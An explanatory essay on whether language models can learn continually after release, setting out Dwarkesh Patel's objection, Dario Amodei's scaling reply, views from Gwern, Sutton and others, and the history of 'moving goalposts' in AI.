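# Continual learning and the record of earlier barriers that AI scaling overcame

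## The continual learning objection and the reply to it

Continual learning means that a system makes lasting improvements from its own experience after release, without losing what it already knew. People do this when they start a new job, but the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly do not, because their developers stop training them before release. Critics of short timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all human knowledge work, see this gap as a main reason to expect AGI later. Their opponents reply that critics have repeatedly said language models could not gain a particular ability, and that newer models then gained it.

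### How developers build and release a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple units whose connections each carry a number. These numbers, called weights, determine what the model does with any text it receives. They start out random. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes training as gradually adjusting the weights until the network responds usefully. Learning, in this strict sense, is a change in the weights.

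Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from trillions of tokens of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, which trains the model by rewarding outcomes. Some rewards reflect human judgements of the model's answers, and developers use them to make the model behave appropriately. Other rewards are automatic, for example when the model solves a maths problem correctly or writes code that passes its tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described RL with automatic rewards as the major new stage of training in 2025. He adds that models trained this way learn on their own to break problems into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025).

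Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A released model has frozen weights, which don't change when a user praises an answer or corrects the same error ten times. Freezing the weights lets safety testers examine the same model that the public will later use. It also helps protect the model from malicious users, who, as Transformer points out, could easily corrupt a model that changed with every piece of feedback.

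The context window does change during use. It is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Context windows have become very large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold roughly two million tokens, or about 25 novels. But the window empties between sessions, and the next conversation starts from the same weights as the last. Some products partly make up for this with a memory feature, which saves notes in a separate database and places them in the new context window. This is how a chatbot can greet a returning user by name.

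### What counts as continual learning

A memory feature lets a model look up stored information, much as it would read an uploaded file. This is easy to confuse with continual learning, but storing a fact doesn't necessarily make anyone better at a task. For example, an apprentice can write down every customer complaint and still do the work badly.

In-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or instructions in its context window with no change to its weights, comes closer. If a user shows a model a few customer letters, each marked with the department that should handle it, the model can usually sort the next letter correctly. The improvement is quick, but according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, the knowledge disappears before the next conversation.

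Developers also periodically collect feedback, then train, test and release a new version of their model. These improvements last, and some of them may come from users' experience. But the developer decides what goes into each version and when, and the model learns nothing from its users between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the difference with an imaginary coding assistant. Its developers train it in January, so it has no information about software libraries released in March. It cannot learn a team's conventions, and it repeats a mistake that the team has corrected a hundred times. If the assistant could learn continually, each accepted or rejected suggestion would change its weights, and after six months of use it would differ from the model the developers released.

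The last part of the definition, about not losing what the system already knew, excludes a common failure called catastrophic forgetting. When developers train a network on new material, the changes to its weights can overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers first observed this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and developers still guard against it by mixing old material with the new. An assistant that mastered one client's house style but forgot French in the process would not meet the definition.

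The Oxford initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to a model's weights. The argument about AGI mostly concerns the wider question of whether a system gets better at its work by doing it and then stays better, by whatever means. A model with frozen weights might in principle meet this wider definition if its notes or context window could carry the improvement from one day to the next. Whether they can is one of the main points in dispute.

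### Patel's essay of June 2025

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave the objection much of its present form in a June essay on why his timelines had lengthened. He disagreed with the common view that today's models would transform the economy even if all progress stopped. He thought large companies had left their workflows unchanged because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of a language model, not because the companies were stodgy.

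Patel drew his evidence from his own production work. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools around language models. He asked the models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips worth posting on social media, and sometimes write an essay with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output, so they ought to suit a language model very well, but he scored the models at five out of ten. The score troubled him less than how little he could do to raise it. He could reword the standing instructions, but he could not give the kind of general feedback that turns a mediocre new employee into a good one. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

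Patel explained the point with an analogy to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the result and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, so that the next student has to play from the notes alone. No student would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became. Patel claimed that users of language models are in this teacher's position, because each new session is like a new student. But playing the saxophone is a physical skill that is hard to put into words. Editing a transcript is much easier to explain in writing, so the analogy probably makes the case look stronger than it is for office work in general.

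Patel considered letting the model learn within a session as one way around the problem. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were poor, but its suggestions could become good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it his version. The model lost this understanding of his taste when the session ended. Another possibility is to compress each session into a written summary and carry that forward, as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code does when a session grows long. He expected such summaries to be brittle in fields other than software engineering, because much of what workers in those fields know is never written down. Even in software, he had seen Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

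Patel was also doubtful about further RL. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone building a training exercise for each part of their job. He could imagine a future model that takes a general comment from its user and sets itself suitable practice problems, but this sounded very hard to him, and he did not know how well it would carry over to different kinds of work.

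Patel used this argument to estimate that if AI progress stalled completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that white-collar work would be automated within about five years even if progress stalled, because companies could easily collect the necessary data on each task. The two estimates differ largely because Bricken reasoned about individual tasks and Patel about whole jobs. Patel accepted that a model could do many subtasks passably, and noted that Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, could already rewrite his transcripts. He still paid a person to do it because the person would learn his preferences. He offered no calculation for the 25% figure, so it is best read as a considered guess.

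Despite this complaint, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar role. His test case was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands a channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. He considered seven years a long time in this field, since the first GPT model had appeared only seven years earlier. He also thought the consequences would be enormous, because copies of one model could work in many different jobs and pool everything they learned. In his view, the public would probably see a broken early version long before one that learned like a person, because AI companies have a strong incentive to release new methods quickly.

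The essay is limited as evidence, because it rests on one employer's experience with a few editorial tasks and the models of mid-2025, and its scores are impressions. Its central observation is stronger, because it follows from how developers release their models and does not depend on Patel's skill in using them. In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the chief executive of Anthropic, Patel rated the models at perhaps seven out of ten for finding clips, but repeated his complaint that he had no continuing way to help them improve. The better score presumably came from newer models, and his corrections to the older ones had contributed nothing to it. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel's diagnosis some months after the essay appeared.

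### The argument from the record

The reply to Patel is an argument from past cases. Critics said in turn that language models could not achieve common sense, few-shot learning (doing a new task after seeing only a handful of examples) or multi-step reasoning. Models gained each of these abilities with scaling (raising compute, data and model size while keeping the method broadly the same) and modest changes of method. Continual learning is the latest such barrier, so the past gives some reason to expect that models will overcome it in the same way.

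The reply disputes less of Patel's position than it may seem to. He already gives even odds of a solution within seven years, and he never claimed that language models would be permanently unable to learn on the job. At most, the record of earlier barriers could show that his date is too late or that the solution will require less novelty than he supposed.

People in this debate tend to conflate two kinds of claim. An impossibility claim holds that a method cannot produce a particular ability. Patel made a mild one, limited to the next few years, when he wrote of current models that there was "no obvious way to slot in online, continuous learning". A sufficiency claim holds that a particular ability is the last thing missing for AGI. Patel also came close to making one of these when he suggested that an AI capable of such learning might quickly become, in effect, a superintelligence without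 further algorithmic advances.

A person can hold either claim without the other, and different evidence counts against each. An impossibility claim fails once the method produces the ability, and a sufficiency claim fails if a system has the ability but is still not AGI. A model that reasons well but cannot hold down an office job would refute both the claim that language models would never reason and the claim that reasoning was all they lacked. A long list of barriers that scaling has overcome may therefore encourage people who trust in scaling while also suggesting that people are poor judges of how much remains to be done.

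Four views of continual learning have emerged. Dario Amodei, in his interview with Patel, said that earlier barriers had tended to dissolve as compute grew and that continual learning might not be a barrier at all. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, that each solved problem reveals something else that is missing. The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik consider the problem different in kind from the earlier ones and propose a new design in which the system directs its own learning, as described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on Patel's June essay, accept that the gap is real but see a fairly short research path to closing it.

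## The view that scale will remove this barrier too

Amodei made his argument most fully in Patel's February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*. Patel asked why solving continual learning wouldn't just expose some other missing ability. Amodei replied that continual learning "might not be a barrier at all", and pointed to earlier supposed barriers in machine learning that ended up "kind of dissolving within the big blob of compute".

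Amodei recalled that people once asked how a model could keep track of nouns and verbs. Later they said that models grasped syntax but not semantics (the grammar of a sentence but not its meaning), or that models had found only statistical correlations. Then they said that models could not reason, and models went on to do very well at code and mathematics. Amodei named no critics and gave no dates, so his account is not yet evidence that the history went this way. It also mixes complaints about what models can do, which good results can answer, with complaints about how they do it, which a sceptic can keep making whatever the results are. The claim that models can't reason is mostly of the first kind, and the claim that they find only correlations is of the second. Continual learning belongs with the first kind, because anyone can check whether a system gets better at a job over six months.

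### The big blob of compute

The phrase comes from "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document Amodei says he wrote in 2017. Researchers then tended to treat robotics, game playing and reasoning as separate problems with separate methods. Amodei argued that clever methods mattered much less than people thought, and that progress depended mostly on a few general factors.

He remembers listing seven. Four are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that can keep driving improvement however large the training run gets, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in RL. The last two, normalisation and conditioning, keep the network's calculations numerically stable.

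He gives the list from memory, and one detail is slightly off. He recalls that OpenAI's first GPT model, GPT-1, had just come out when he wrote the document, but the technology newsletter Big Technology (2025) dates GPT-1 to 2018. Either way, he wrote it before most of the successes he now cites, so he can fairly claim to have predicted them in outline.

The hypothesis covers the training objective as well as model size, so Amodei can count RL as scaling where someone else might call it a new method. This helps the hypothesis fit the evidence but also makes it harder to refute. If continual learning turned out to need a new kind of data and a new objective, he could still say that scaling had solved it.

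All seven ingredients also concern training, whereas continual learning happens after release. To apply them to continual learning, Amodei must also claim that enough training makes a model general enough to handle situations its training didn't cover.

### What broad data did for GPT-2

Amodei's main evidence for that claim comes from OpenAI's early models. GPT-1 trained on roughly a billion words of literary text, much of it fan fiction as he remembers it. When such a model got better at predicting that text, it did not get much better at predicting other kinds. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which covered far more subjects, and the model began to generalise. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. It was roughly fitting a straight line to the numbers (linear regression), although it had never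 seen that list.

Amodei thinks RL is now going through the same change. Developers began with narrow tasks such as mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are adding many other kinds of work. He says results on these tasks are log-linear in the length of training, so each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. Other companies have published curves showing this pattern for mathematics contests. Amodei said Anthropic sees it across a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures.

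Patel asked why companies train models on particular office programs such as Slack if the models can learn as they work. Amodei answered that developers don't intend to cover every skill, just as they never intended pretraining to cover every possible sentence. He said they want the training to be varied enough for the model to handle a program it has not seen.

The comparison with GPT-2 has two weaknesses. GPT-2 was also about ten times larger than GPT-1, and Big Technology describes it as effectively the same model made bigger, so this case alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from broader data. The more serious weakness is that OpenAI only had to collect broad text that already existed on the internet, whereas developers have to build broad RL tasks. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that a thousand copies of a model can practise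 the same coding problem on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labour. Generalisation from RL could therefore arrive as Amodei expects but take much longer than it did with text.

### Sutton and Gwern

Amodei considers his hypothesis basically the same as "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that could use growing amounts of computation had eventually beaten those programs. A person can accept this lesson about which kinds of method win and still doubt that language models are the right general method. Sutton himself doubts it, and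 he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen defended a position much closer to Amodei's. He was responding to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 and which had 117 times as many weights as GPT-2. Gwern argued that intelligence may need only simple networks and simple learning rules, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. He thought that very large simple networks would develop many human-like properties that researchers believed required complicated designs. He called this pattern the "blessings of scale".

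Gwern also suggested why it might happen. A large network can represent a huge number of partial solutions to its training task. Some only memorise examples, and these do well early in training. If the data is limited, memorising is good enough and the network never gets further. But no network can memorise every sum on the internet. With enough data, a solution that actually does addition predicts the text better and takes up less room than an enormous table of answers, so training comes to favour it. Gwern thought the same pressure could produce the ability to learn. Internet text contains countless slightly different small tasks, and a general procedure for working out the task from its context would work better than a separate solution for each one.

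Gwern found similar results outside language. In one set of video games, agents that trained on hundreds of levels mastered those levels and got worse at others, while agents that trained on thousands began to succeed at levels they had never seen. A network that trained on many variations of a simulated robot hand learned to test its surroundings and adjust to them during use. Gwern quotes Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher, who said of one such result that a system with memory, trained by RL on a series of related tasks, will inevitably learn how to learn.

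If Gwern is right, an ability doesn't need its own mechanism just because nobody has designed one, though much of the pessimism about continual learning assumes it does. His examples give less support to the idea that scale will produce lasting learning. The robot hand's network kept what it learned in temporary internal activity, GPT-3 kept it in the context window, and neither carried anything over to the next run. The examples are evidence that scale can produce quick adaptation, the part of continual learning that language models already have to some degree.

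Gwern admitted that the scaling hypothesis is hard to prove in advance. He had expected the gains to start levelling off by about 100 billion weights, so GPT-3, at 175 billion, surprised him. His explanation of the blessings of scale was also tentative, and researchers were still debating the questions it addressed.

### The argument in steps

The case these writers make can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

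1. Critics said that language models could not gain certain abilities, such as grasping meaning or reasoning, without a fundamentally new method.
2. Later language models gained those abilities.
3. The models gained them mainly through more compute and more and broader data, with modest changes of method.
4. Continual learning is like those abilities in the ways that mattered.
5. So language models will probably gain continual learning too, through more scale and modest changes of method.

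The third premise depends heavily on what counts as "modest". Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier and "turned out just to be RL" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). He saw letting a model write out its steps and rewarding right answers as a small change. But it added a training stage with a different objective, so a critic who had said in 2022 that next-token prediction alone would never produce good reasoning could claim to have been right.

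Amodei also said on the podcast that every new version of Claude brings improvements to its architecture, data and training methods. This is in some tension with the view that cleverness hardly matters, but the two are compatible if the improvements are the ordinary kind that engineers make every year and none of them required a new theory of intelligence. On this reading, he expects continual learning to need no more invention than RL for reasoning did.

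Amodei's best support for the fourth premise is a comparison between the stages of a model's training and the ways people learn. He concedes that there is a "genuine puzzle", since models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters. His answer is that evolution has already given the brain much of its structure, whereas a model starts with random weights, so pretraining has to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in a lifetime. He places in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. If this is right, models may not lack any faculty for learning, but may divide learning differently between stages. He offered the comparison as a way of thinking about the problem and said that he did not know the full answer.

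### Two versions of the claim

Amodei makes a strong claim and a weaker one, and he moves between them quickly enough that they are easy to confuse.

The strong claim is that the lack of continual learning may not be a barrier. Pretraining and RL already give a model much wider knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning lets it adapt to the task it is given. Amodei told Patel that this combination might be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a very large number of AI systems that each match a Nobel Prize winner in intellect. He was not certain, but he expected it to achieve a large part of this.

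His answer about Patel's video editor shows how this would work. He imagined a model that could look through Patel's earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what viewers had written online, and question Patel and his staff before doing the job. It would gather at the start what a human editor absorbs over months. This could work well where the knowledge is on record or somebody can state it, but it would work less well for the unwritten taste that Patel values in his editors.

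The weaker claim is that continual learning is a real problem but that known methods will soon solve it. Amodei said that Anthropic was working on it and that there was a good chance of a solution within "the next year or two", meaning by early 2028. One idea was to make contexts longer, which he regards as a matter of engineering. On the podcast he had also mentioned a scheme in which a system learns during one episode of work in an inner loop and across many episodes in an outer loop. He added that several kinds of learning and memory do allow developers to update the weights.

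The record of earlier barriers supports the weaker claim more directly, because in those cases models gained the ability that critics said they lacked. The strong claim also requires that broad knowledge and temporary adaptation can substitute for lasting improvement. If models kept getting better at separate tasks but still could not do a job over a long period, the strong claim would fail, though the weaker one could still be true.

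Patel pressed Amodei on when an AI would pass the video-editor test, and Amodei gave roughly even odds that it would happen in one to three years. He was 95% to 99% confident that it would happen within ten. Patel's own even-odds date was 2032, so their estimates are only a few years apart. They disagree more about whether much of the economic change has to wait for this ability.

### What Amodei concedes

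Amodei told Patel that some barriers "are real", giving the need for data as an example and adding that continual learning might be another. Models still need far more text than people do, but developers were able to supply it. A real barrier therefore need not stop progress if developers can pay to get past it. They might try the same with continual learning by training models in advance on so many kinds of work that there is little left to learn on the job. But much of what a new employee learns is particular to one employer, and some of it doesn't exist until the work begins.

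He is less confident about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He already sees skills carrying over to such tasks from the ones developers can check, and he is almost sure this will continue, but he allows that it might not go far enough. In July 2025 he also estimated a 20% to 25% chance that models would stop improving within the following two years, perhaps because data or compute ran out.

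### How his position moved

Amodei made his best-known remark on the subject on a podcast that premiered on 30 July 2025, though Transformer dates it to August. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and that scale "plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" would solve it. He did not describe the evidence. He also argued that language models could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved the problem, just as ten million Nobel Prize winners who could never read another textbook would still make many breakthroughs in biology.

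By February 2026 he had gone further and thought that models might reach the country of geniuses without continual learning, a claim about their capabilities as well as their economic effects. Around the same time he publicly doubted that continual learning was necessary, and raised the possibility of leaving it out to keep AI systems safe. If developers did that, its absence would be their choice, and we could infer little from it about how hard continual learning is to achieve.

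Amodei's later statements in 2026 are mostly about the pace of development. In September he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on future models. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Neither announcement deals with continual learning, so they don't show that he has changed his mind about it. But they make his forecast harder to judge, because Anthropic could now miss his date partly by choosing to slow down.

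### Others who share the view

As the head of Anthropic, Amodei has a commercial interest in believing that scale will be enough. Big Technology reported in 2025 that the company had raised nearly $20 billion and expected to lose about $3 billion that year, and investors are more likely to pay for larger models if they think those models will overcome the remaining obstacles. But Amodei held this belief long before he had a company to fund. He traces it to Baidu, the Chinese search company he joined in 2014, where he saw speech recognition improve smoothly as his team enlarged its models.

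Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas is more definite. Transformer quotes him predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. Outside the big commercial laboratories, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI holds a view close to Amodei's strong claim. He called continual learning a distraction that AI researchers find irresistible, and wrote that if developers keep scaling, they will get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

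The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees with Amodei. He wrote that language models would have a transformational impact even if they stayed at about their current level and never learned continually. This was Amodei's fallback position in July 2025, and it leaves open whether the problem will be solved. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz also judged that Amodei was mostly right about generalisation, because skills that models learn on checkable tasks often carry over to other tasks, though with some loss. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and some other places, but Mowshowitz thought the prediction was "still clearly wrong".

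Patel himself sets out the optimists' case in his essay on learning on the job. They expect more training to overcome today's supposedly fundamental deficits, just as it overcame the supposedly fundamental problems of language research. He adds in their favour that although models may need a million times more examples than people do during training, a developer pays for that training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Users care how quickly the model learns within a session, and Patel agrees that this has been improving.

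## The view that each solved problem shows another is missing

In an essay of 2 December 2025, two months before he interviewed Amodei, Patel wrote that researchers kept solving what he and others had thought were the last obstacles to AGI: general understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning. Yet no system met his working definition of AGI, which was the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He admitted that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that his old idea of what AGI requires had been too narrow.

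Optimists about AI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a test with a harder one once a machine has passed it. Patel thought the accusation was often fair, because people easily forget how much AI has improved in a decade. But he also thought that moving the goalposts was sometimes a rational response to surprise. He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but would still not have automated all knowledge work. He expected that he would then again be naming further abilities that models lacked.

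### Why a solved problem may leave the job undone

Patel illustrated the gap between abilities and jobs with a dinner conversation. A biologist said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thought the researcher was right about the task but had missed what makes the biologist useful. Her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and next week she will have another small task specific to that laboratory. It would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for each such task.

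He also quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who pointed out that companies pay experts billions of dollars to write questions and model answers aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. A higher score may therefore show that developers prepared a model well for one kind of question, and be weaker evidence of how well it would do work that nobody prepared it for.

This spending raises the question that Patel later put to Amodei about training on office programs. In the essay he posed it as a dilemma: if models will soon learn on the job, such training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He thought the companies' behaviour suggested that they expected models to keep learning poorly on the job. But such training can be worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job. Patel himself allowed that it is cheaper to teach a common tool once than to have every copy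 of a model learn it separately, and a company that expects a better learner in three years still wants a product that can use Excel this year.

Patel had better grounds for doubting that RL would improve as predictably as pretraining had. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who pieced together OpenAI's published charts and suggested that RL might need about a million times more compute to produce a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next. Patel acknowledged that the public data were scarce.

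Differences between workers may also explain why clever models bring in less revenue than people expected. In an essay passage that appears in Grilo (2026), *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. If so, anyone who compares a model with the median worker will overestimate what it can add. The same reasoning implies that this value will jump once models match the best people, so it gives no reason to expect progress to stay slow forever.

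Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning had. GPT-3 demonstrated in-context learning in 2020, and developers were still improving it five years later. He expected some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026. He thought this would be real progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

### Two counts of the same record

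In the February 2026 interview, Patel reminded Amodei of his prediction three years earlier that by about 2026 a person could talk to an AI system for an hour and find it hard to tell from a generally well-educated human. Patel agreed that this had come true. But he had privately expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not.

He later asked whether solving continual learning would only expose another gap, and gave the idea's history as a reason to think it would. He said that people were not talking about continual learning a couple of years earlier, and that they began to suspect it was missing when models with expert knowledge turned out to be less useful than expected.

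This view generalizes from the same history that Amodei uses. Amodei counts failed predictions that models could not do something, such as reason, while Patel counts failed predictions that a particular ability would be enough, such as his own belief that a system which converses like an educated person could do an educated person's job. The hour-long conversation is an example of both. Both generalizations can therefore hold in the future, since models could gain continual learning within a few years and still be unable to do most jobs.

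Nathan Lambert, who expects further scaling to bring human-like learning, comes close to this combined view. He expects models to become superhuman at some engineering work within a few years, but wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that faster engineering would not make them "dramatically different in nature".

However, Patel gave little evidence for his induction. He wrote of what "we thought" was sufficient, but he named nobody who had published the view that few-shot learning or reasoning would complete AGI. His evidence is mostly his memory of his own expectations, just as Amodei's list of failed objections had no names or dates. Patel also believes that AGI is possible, so he must accept that predicting one more missing ability will eventually be wrong, and past successes don't show when.

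The induction also doesn't show how long the next gap will take to close. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote in November that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said this was most of a decade away, but rapid progress in mathematics changed his mind. He argued that AI research, like the parts of mathematics where models do best, has many results that a computer can check, and that automating this research would compress years of progress into one.

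In December 2025, Patel had called a similar idea "super implausible". He could not see how an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the method for AGI, which people had sought for most of a century. He still thinks models have gaps. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that could solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics but "can't be my video editor". But he now thinks automated AI researchers may find the missing abilities quickly.

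Others who accept that a lot is missing have kept longer forecasts. Later that month, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, though Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

### The AI effect

The complaint about moving goalposts is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing discussed people who grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do some further thing, X. The examples he collected include learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly and doing something really new.

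Turing thought people reached these conclusions by generalizing carelessly from the thousands of machines they had seen. Each was built for a narrow purpose and useless for anything else, and people took those limits to be permanent features of machinery. He attributed many of the limits to the small storage capacity of the machines of his day, which is close to what Amodei says about compute. Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine might do something rarely impressed anyone who had denied it was possible, because they regarded any mechanical method as rather base.

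Turing's list shows that critics did not invent learning from experience as a test after language models had passed the others. But the phrase now refers to a harder test. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that improved by playing against itself, which was learning from experience in an ordinary sense. Patel wants a system that can learn a whole job from an employer's comments and its own mistakes. An optimist could reasonably say that machines passed Turing's version long ago and that Patel's is a new test.

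Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the remark famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", and added that once somebody programs a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as an essential part of real thinking. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), describes a chorus of critics who responded to each success, such as a program that played good draughts, by saying that it wasn't thinking. Writers now call this tendency to discount each success the AI effect.

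The AI effect can be plain prejudice, as Turing suspected, but it can also follow from a real discovery. People once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play excellent chess, because the people who play excellent chess have it. When a machine with no other abilities beat those players, people learned that excellent chess doesn't require general intelligence.

### Telling honest revision from evasion

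Three questions help to separate the two: whether the critic stated the criterion beforehand, whether the critic offered it as necessary or as sufficient for intelligence, and whether the critic now admits what the machine achieved. The second matters because a critic who called chess merely necessary can consistently deny that a machine is intelligent if it masters chess but can't hold a conversation. If the critic called chess sufficient, they must either accept that the machine is intelligent or withdraw the claim.

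In the same 1979 book, Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as a person. In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His change of mind passes the test because he admitted both the machine's success and his own error, even though it looks exactly like the AI effect.

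Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code is a more awkward case from the laboratories' side. He gave a criterion and a date in advance. When he told Patel that the prediction had come true in some places, he also called it a very weak criterion. He complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. That correction is fair, because writing most of the code isn't enough to replace an engineer. The harder stages he set out were writing all the code, then doing all of today's software engineering tasks, then reducing demand for engineers by 90%. But he limited the original claim to some places after the date had passed, which made it easier to satisfy, and he didn't concede that the broader version had failed.

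Patel does fairly well on the same test. He says Gemini 3 proved his 2020 expectations wrong, but he hadn't published them, so nobody can check them. However, he admits what models have achieved, and since June 2025 he has kept the same video-editor test while changing his forecast of when AI will pass it.

Anthropic defined one of its thresholds in advance. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some sceptics objected that Anthropic had removed much of the underlying data from the public report, and others that its spending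 on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to change the standard later, but outsiders still need the data to check whether the company has reached it.

### Revenue, automation and slow adoption

Patel's case that knowledge work remains to be automated relies heavily on AI companies' revenue. In December 2025 he argued that if models had reached the level of AGI, customers would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude (about ten thousand times) lower, which probably overstated the gap. In February Patel put all human wages at upwards of $50 trillion, and Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue alone had reached $9 billion to $10 billion a year by the end of 2025. Those figures give a gap of about five thousand times, and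 counting other companies' revenue would narrow it further. The gap is still enormous, so Patel's error doesn't show that AGI had already arrived.

Revenue is a better test of usefulness than an examination score, because customers soon stop paying for a product that is impressive but not useful. But customers can pay much less than the work is worth to them. Patel himself expects fierce competition between AI companies to continue, and competition lowers prices. A model that did a $100,000 job for $1,000 would automate the job but add very little to revenue. Measuring automation directly avoids this problem but has another, because jobs change. Amodei expects that when models can do all of today's software engineering tasks, engineers will take on new ones, so a company could still employ engineers after automating everything they did in 2026.

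The remaining question is how much of the gap comes from slow adoption, or diffusion. Patel dismissed this explanation as "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He cited the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's observation that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy at once. In his view, an AI with comparable abilities should be able to do so even more easily, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could hire copies of a model that had already proved itself instead of taking a risk on someone unknown. If existing companies hesitated, Patel told Amodei, a data centre full of geniuses could start its own company.

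Amodei replied that diffusion was real but rejected the idea that AI would spread as slowly as earlier technologies. He gave the example of Claude Code, which is easy for a developer to install. Individual developers and young companies adopt such products many months before a large enterprise does. The enterprise has to satisfy its lawyers and security staff, persuade its executives to spend perhaps $50 million, and then organise the change for some 3,000 developers. Since they are all buying the same product, differences in the model's ability can't explain the delay. He imagined models improving fast and then, somewhat later, spreading fast through the economy.

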